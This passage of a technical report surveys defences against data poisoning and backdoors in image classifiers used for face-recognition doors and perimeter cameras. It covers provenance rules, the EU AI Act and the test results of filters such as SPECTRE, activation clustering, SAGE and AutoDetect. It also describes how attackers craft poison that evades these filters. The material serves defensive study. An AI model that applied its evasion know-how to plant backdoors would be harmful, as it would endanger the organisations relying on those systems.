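Some of the other advice is poorly suited to backdoors. The NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but extra clean text didn't protect the language models that Souly and colleagues tested later that year. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a system's performance as a likely sign of attack and gradual ones as natural drift, but a backdoor may not change ordinary performance.

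NIST gives provenance a smaller role. Its 2025 report recommends access controls and records of a dataset's origin and integrity to reduce some of the risk of targeted poisoning. Its separate list of defences against backdoors doesn't include these measures. This may only reflect how the report is organised, because a hash can expose an added photograph whatever the attacker's aim. For data downloaded from the web, NIST also recommends that providers publish hashes and users check them. Elsewhere it suggests protecting a dataset this way after it has been cleaned, which is sensible because signing a dataset doesn't remove any poisoned images already in it.

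ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sets more formal requirements. Developers have to keep an audit trail that covers their datasets, use version control and give people only the access they need. They also have to document where public training data came from, and should record at least the download address and time. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", and this record would let them check whether a reported attack affected their data.

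The standard requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release, but it has no similar requirement for datasets. A company that buys an embedding model could therefore check that it received the file the manufacturer released. This would rule out tampering in transit, but not poisoning in the manufacturer's own training data. The standard builds on a British government code of practice. According to a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, the government planned to update the code to match the standard.

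In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that government agencies should require provenance controls when a dataset or model is being created, not only when a system is deployed. Early controls matter because a hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the hash was computed.

The joint guidance, the NIST report and the ETSI standard base their advice on provenance on engineering argument, and none of them supports it with a trial that compared poisoning attempts with and without the controls. The lack of trials matters less for hashes and signatures, because their guarantees come from well-studied cryptography. The benefit of reading logs or labelling everything twice depends on how carefully people do it, which a company could measure by planting harmless false labels and counting how many its staff found.

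### Doors and fences under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 5 of *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires these systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and deal with attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. It doesn't specify hashes, logs or double labelling. The paragraph begins with a general duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't describe an authorised annotator, but the sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so it probably covers insiders too.

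The biometric part of the Act's high-risk list, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A door that reads a badge and compares the visitor's face with that one employee's record does only this, so it isn't high-risk under the biometric heading. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions "security access to premises".

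A door without badges, which compares each visitor with everyone enrolled, is harder to classify because the visitor does not claim an identity for the system to confirm. But the recital also excludes systems that confirm a person's identity only to give access to premises, which could cover such a door. The answer is uncertain because recitals help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding.

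The biometric heading probably doesn't cover the fence camera either. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines biometric identification as establishing who somebody is by comparing biometric data. A detector that outputs only "person" doesn't do this, although a system that also compared intruders' faces with a watch list would. A camera on a power station's fence might come under the heading for critical infrastructure.

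These exclusions reflect the harms the Act was meant to prevent. Recital 54, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the high-risk class for remote identification by the danger of biased results and discrimination, which is a different kind of problem from a burglar getting into a server room.

The duty in Article 15 doesn't yet apply, even to systems on the list. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even after that date, a company can't rely on Article 15 to require signed training data or double labelling for an ordinary badge-and-face door. A company that wants them would do better to write them into its contract with the supplier.

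## Tests of filters that look for poisoned examples

A company's records can't show that an attacker poisoned a photograph before it arrived. To look for such photographs, the company can use a filter, a program that gives each training example a suspicion score and deletes the highest-scoring ones. Dey and Islam point out that designing a filter involves choosing the features it uses to compare images, the score, and the rule for deletion.

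### Looking for an unusual direction

The older filters take their features from a model trained on the suspect data. In the office example, the company would train its classifier on all 10,050 photographs and record each photograph's embedding in the last layer before the final decision. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains why the poisoned photographs should stand out in these embeddings. The model labels both genuine photographs of Employee 17 and photographs of strangers in green glasses as "Employee 17", but it responds to his face in the former and to the glasses in the latter.

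Tran, Li and Mądry based a score on this difference in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The filter handles one class at a time. It computes the average m of the class's embeddings, subtracts m from each embedding, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. An example with embedding r then gets the score

score = [(r − m)·v]²

which is the square of its distance from the average along v.

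Suppose Employee 17's folder holds ten photographs, two of them poisoned, and an embedding has two numbers. The first varies with the person's pose, and the second responds to the glasses. Four genuine photographs are at (1, 0) and four at (−1, 0), while the poisoned ones are at (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The average is (0, 1). Subtracting it from every embedding leaves first numbers whose squares add up to 10 and second numbers whose squares add up to 40, so v points along the second axis. Each genuine photograph scores (−1)² = 1, and each poisoned one scores 4² = 16.

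With a fainter trigger, the poisoned photographs might be at (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The squares of the second numbers add up to only 6.4, so v points along the first number, which has nothing to do with the glasses. All ten photographs score 1, and the filter can't separate the poisoned ones from the genuine ones. In general, a poisoned share q at a distance D from the genuine photographs adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance. If the natural variance is 1, the added variance exceeds it only when D is above 2.5 for a folder that is 20% poisoned, or above about 10 for one that is 1% poisoned.

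Tran and colleagues tested the score on poisoned examples with visible triggers and false labels. Filtering by the score removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples, and the retrained model misclassified triggered pictures at a rate within 1% of a clean model's.

The score did much worse against an attack with correct labels. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash altered ordinary pictures of the target class so that their embeddings resembled those of pictures with the trigger, and kept the trigger itself out of the training set. They ran the filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and set it to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged no poisoned images, while a random selection of 135 would have included about 17.

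SPECTRE, a later filter, is designed to keep natural variation from hiding the poison. It estimates the average and spread of the clean examples, then rescales the embeddings so that the clean examples have the same spread in every direction. In the example with the faint trigger, suppose that clean photographs have a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 0.2 in the second. Dividing each number by its standard deviation puts the poisoned photographs 10 units away instead of 2, and the direction that represents the glasses again has the greatest variation. Because the clean photographs aren't known in advance, SPECTRE uses robust estimates, which a minority of unusual examples can't distort much.

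The filter SPECTRE doesn't always work. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack called DOORPING. SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned pictures in one collection, SVHN, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another, STL10.

### Splitting a class into groups

Activation clustering uses the same embeddings but looks for a separate group instead of a direction. It reduces each embedding to fewer numbers, then uses the k-means algorithm to divide each class into two groups, so that every example is close to the centre of its own group. Ideally, Employee 17's folder would split into the 200 genuine photographs and the 50 photographs of strangers.

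Guo and colleagues note that k-means divides every class in two, poisoned or not. The filter therefore needs another test, such as whether one group is unusually small or how far apart the groups are. Tao and colleagues measured this separation using the natural triggers they had found in normally trained models. Many sets of clean images scored as high as sets that included triggered images, and some scored higher.

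### Comparing an image with its label

Other scores measure how well an example's label fits the image. A neighbour check finds the k examples with the most similar embeddings and calculates

d = (neighbours with a different label) / k

If a photograph of Employee 8 in green glasses has the label "Employee 17", and 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours have other labels, d is 0.9. A simple rule would delete every example with a d above 0.5.

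A prototype check compares the embedding with the average embedding of each class:

p = (highest similarity to any class average) − (similarity to its own label's average)

If the same photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to Employee 8's average and 0.35 to Employee 17's, p is 0.45. An example that is most similar to its own label's average scores zero. False labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam's version recomputes each average without the 20% of the class furthest from it.

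Both checks can find a face labeled with the wrong name. They have much less evidence to use when every label is correct, as when Employee 17 himself wears the green glasses.

### The same check in different features

Dey and Islam tested how much the neighbour check depends on the choice of features. They used FLIP, the label-only attack, to change 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, then ran the same check with different features. They measured AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random poisoned example gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

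For an attack that makes the model classify dog images containing the trigger as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, hardly better than guessing. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was never trained on the labels, and 0.995 with features from a control network that had the poisoned model's architecture but was trained on the correct labels.

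The control shows that the network's design wasn't the problem. Training on false labels had moved the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their nearest neighbours also had the label "cat" and the check found no disagreement. The 0.995 is only a benchmark, because a company that had the correct labels wouldn't need the filter.

Activation clustering did much worse with DINOv2's features than with the poisoned model's. Within the cat class, its AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.122, and it split the class almost in half. The method relies on a separate group of poisoned examples that forms while the poisoned model trains, and it doesn't compare an example's label with those of similar images.

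The DINOv2 result may also be less useful for faces. DINOv2 distinguishes the CIFAR-10 classes well, with 96.3% accuracy when images are classified only by their neighbours, but Dey and Islam warn that useful neighbourhoods may not form for unfamiliar kinds of image. A general image model might group staff photographs by clothing or background instead of by person. A face-embedding model would probably be better, but the company would have to trust the model's supplier.

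### How much honest data a filter deletes

Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier after each filter had removed the examples it flagged. Jha and colleagues, who designed FLIP, had recommended SPECTRE as a defense against it, and the new tests confirmed that SPECTRE can work. The table gives averages over three training runs. The trimmed prototype check in the table uses DINOv2 features.

| Attack and filter | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
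|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no filter | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20% of every class) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototype check | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no filter | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20% of every class) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototype check | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

There were only 1,500 false labels, so even the prototype check deleted at least 1,200 clean pictures in each case. SPECTRE deleted at least 8,500, partly because its scores are comparable only within a class. When Dey and Islam removed the 2,728 pictures with the highest SPECTRE scores from the whole dog-to-cat set, they caught 23% of the poison. Removing the same number from the cat class alone would have caught about 80%, but a company doesn't know which class to search, so it has to remove pictures from every class.

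The other older filters were just as wasteful. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck-to-deer attack, activation clustering deleted about 8,600 correctly labeled pictures and spectral signatures about 11,100, compared with 69 for the prototype check. This comparison slightly favors the prototype check, because the researchers used the true labels to decide where to stop. SPECTRE is also competitive on the dog-to-cat attack if the company knows which class is poisoned.

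Using DINOv2 adds about 8% to the time needed to train the classifier once. SPECTRE roughly doubles that time, because the company has to train a model on the suspect data before it can look for poisoned examples.

On the three harder pairs of classes, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time after the prototype check and retraining. The success rates were 24.3% for dogs classified as cats, 24.4% for cats as dogs and 24.6% for cars as trucks. About six percentage points of the first figure reflect ordinary confusion of dogs with cats.

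The harder pairs contain pictures that could plausibly have either label. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted how many pictures in one class could be given the other class's label without most of their neighbours having a different label. There were none for trucks labelled as deer, but 72 for cars as trucks, 82 for cats as dogs and 265 for dogs as cats. The count doesn't predict how much of the attack will remain after filtering, because the results for the three harder pairs were almost the same. A count of zero may mean that the filter will work, but the researchers tested only one of the 29 pairs with that count. In an access control system, an attacker might similarly get past the filter by labelling pictures of one employee as another who looks similar.

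### Why the best detection score may not give the safest model

When each filter deleted 2,728 pictures from the dog-to-cat set, the filter with the lowest AUROC produced the safest model. Confident Learning in this table is an established method that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to find label errors.

| Filter, with DINOv2 features | AUROC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
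| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototype check, trimmed | 0.951 | 25.7% |

AUROC describes the whole ranking, but the company deletes only the examples at the top. Suppose it has 10,000 honest photographs and 50 poisoned ones, and deletes the 100 with the highest scores. Filter A puts 25 poisoned photographs at the very top and the other 25 halfway down, so it removes half of them, with an AUROC of 0.75. Filter B ranks all 50 just below the 500 most suspicious honest photographs, so it removes none of them, even though its AUROC is 0.95.

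The measured AUROC of 0.967 means that, on average, 3.3% of the clean pictures rank above a falsely labelled one. That is about 1,600 pictures, more than the number of false labels. The neighbour check also produces many ties, because with 20 neighbours it has only 21 possible scores. In the truck-to-deer set, 396 pictures shared the maximum score, and the order in which the filter deleted them depended on their position in the file.

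### Starting from confirmed examples

An investigation may leave a company with a few photographs that it knows are poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a filter for this situation. On CIFAR-10 it starts from 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a different collection. With s for the similarity between a new picture and a verified one, the score is

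score = (sum of exp(τs) over the poisoned pictures) / (sum of exp(τs) over all 22)

The number τ controls how much more a close match counts than a distant one, and SAGE deletes any picture that scores at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and a new picture has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.9, it scores 0.83 and SAGE deletes it. If that similarity is 0.7, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

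Han and colleagues first tested the filter SAGE against three forms of targeted poisoning with correct labels. SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures on average and deleted between 769 and 995 pictures in total. The attack then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. In one of these tests, an older filter, EPIC, reduced the attack's success rate to the same level but deleted about 20,200 pictures, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

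Backdoors were harder to remove when the poisoned pictures had correct labels. The next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after retraining, with 500 poisoned pictures in each case. Narcissus is an attack that computes its trigger without access to the victim's training data, and the other three attacks come from *Wicked Oddities*.

| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
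|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

SAGE kept clean accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9%. Another filter, FLARE, cut the success rate of the three Wicked attacks to about 10% or less, but the retrained models were right only about half the time. SAGE's result is the better compromise, though a trigger that works 27% to 46% of the time would still be a serious fault in a door's access control system.

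Finding the first poisoned examples can be difficult. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with subtle alterations and correct labels. The search would be easier for someone who had seen an intruder's green glasses on a recording. SAGE also assumes that the 20 clean examples are in fact clean, and Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if one of them is poisoned.

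### Asking vision-language models

*From Detection to Correction* describes a filter that needs neither labels nor verified examples. It sends each picture to five vision-language models, which accept images and answer questions about them. The prompt asks them to look for signs of a trigger, such as a sticker, unnatural makeup or glasses that look digitally inserted. The filter flags the picture if at least three models report something suspicious.

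The test used 100 pictures from each of three collections: PubFig and LFW, which contain celebrity faces, and CIFAR-10, which contains objects. The vote flagged all 37 poisoned pictures. It also flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures from PubFig, 1 of 83 from LFW and 2 of 90 from CIFAR-10. The two OpenAI models were at least as accurate as the vote on every collection, but some of the other models were much less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 missed all ten poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and flagged almost half of the clean PubFig faces.

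A filter that found 37 out of 37 poisoned examples could still miss several percent in a larger collection. False alarms are a more immediate problem. At the rates for the two face collections, the company's 10,000 clean photographs would produce about 120 to 560 false alarms, compared with at most 50 correct ones.

The prompt mostly describes signs of editing, which suits the digital makeup and hidden patterns in the test. An unedited photograph of a person wearing green glasses contains no such signs. A stricter prompt that flagged all glasses would catch it, but would also flag every employee who wears prescription glasses. The filter also doesn't compare the face with the name, so it can't find examples poisoned only by a false label.

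A second step adds calculated noise to flagged pictures to cancel the trigger, so they don't have to be deleted. The paper reports that this restored the correct answer for every poisoned picture. The repair step uses a classifier trained only on clean pictures, so a company would need some trusted training data, although the paper says the method needs none.

### Patches in a detector's training data

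A person detector's training pictures contain many objects, so a filter may have to search each picture piece by piece. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, built for military object detection at TNO, a Dutch research organization. The filter uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The network learns from ordinary photographs, so it should reconstruct an artificial patch badly.

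AutoDetect measures the average reconstruction error in every 25-by-25-pixel square and uses the highest as the picture's score. It flags the picture if the score exceeds a limit, such as the 95th percentile of the errors in a set of clean pictures. The autoencoder was trained on MS COCO, a large public collection, and setting the limit for the military pictures required only 99 clean ones.

They pasted a colourful 25 by 25 pixel patch at random places in 320 by 320 pixel pictures. The AUROC was 0.965 on MS COCO, 0.970 on VOC2007 (another collection of everyday photographs) and 0.941 on MilCivVeh (their own set of 1,456 pictures of military and civilian vehicles). With a 10 by 10 pixel patch, the AUROC on MS COCO fell to 0.503, no better than chance. Searching with smaller squares raised this only to 0.632. A picture of a banana was harder to detect than the colourful patch, possibly because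 much of it was a plain white border.

Liezenga and colleagues did not retrain a detector on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much protection the filter gives. The attack also worked poorly on the vehicle pictures. Its highest success rate was 52.2%, with 40% of the training pictures poisoned, and at that level the detector often gave the false class to pictures without a patch. The researchers suspect that the false labels caused more of the errors than the patch did.

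This filter has a more basic weakness in perimeter surveillance. It searches for things that look out of place in a photograph, and a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear looks ordinary. A check for people without bounding boxes would be more likely to find those poisoned images.

### Attackers who know the filter

Filters based on a poisoned model's embeddings assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in those embeddings. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed this separation for a range of existing attacks. They then designed poison whose embeddings blend in with those of clean examples while the trigger keeps working, and the filters performed poorly against it.

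Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knows how the filter scores labels and changes only those that will still score as acceptable. On the dog-to-cat pair, the prototype check, which had earlier given the safest model, found 1.4% of the false labels designed to evade it. The neighbour check found 58.5% of the same labels. The neighbour check was also harder to evade directly, since the attacker could place only 5 false labels that would score as acceptable, compared with 579 for the prototype check.

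Hiding from the filter cut the attack's success rate from 95% to about 30% at most, even without a filter. Deleting 5% of the data then lowered it by only another four or five points, and switching to the other check brought no clear benefit. In one comparison, the success rate was only about two points lower with a filter that caught 45% of the false labels than with one that caught 28%. A more capable attacker might do better, because this one could choose which pictures to relabel but couldn't redesign the false labels.

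Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who knows about it. They expect varied poison to be the main threat, because SAGE depends on the unknown poisoned pictures resembling the two verified ones.

### Honest photographs that look like poison

A filter that deletes unusual examples will also delete unpoisoned ones. Suppose an employee has 200 photographs and wears a woollen hat in 20 of them. If the hat moves her embedding by 5 units, as the glasses did in the earlier example, the direction of that shift becomes the direction of greatest variation in her folder. Her photographs without the hat score 0.25 and those with it score about 20, which is higher than the 16 scored by the photographs of strangers in green glasses.

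A rule that deletes the top 20% of every class would remove all 20 photographs with the hat. The retraining data would then contain no pictures of her wearing it, and the door might not open for her on cold days. The same could happen to someone who only sometimes wears a headscarf or a safety helmet. The fault might not show up in ordinary accuracy figures if few test photographs include headwear.

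Neighbour checks can also flag correct labels. If ten employees wear the same yellow helmet and the features respond more to helmets than to faces, each photograph's nearest neighbours will be labelled with other people's names. The check will then treat all the labels as suspicious.

Including rare cases among the verified clean examples should reduce wrongful deletions. SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 pictures when Han and colleagues chose its clean examples evenly from all the classes, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they chose them at random, which could leave some classes with too few. A company could apply the same idea by including verified photographs of staff in the headwear they wear at work.

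It could also have somebody check the photographs the filter flags instead of deleting them all. A person who knows the staff could go through 100 flagged photographs in a few minutes, keeping those of staff in hats and removing those of strangers. But a manufacturer that trains an embedding model on millions of faces has nobody who knows them all. Even at the lower of the two false-alarm rates for faces in the vision-language test, the filter would wrongly flag about 31,000 of 2.6 million photographs.
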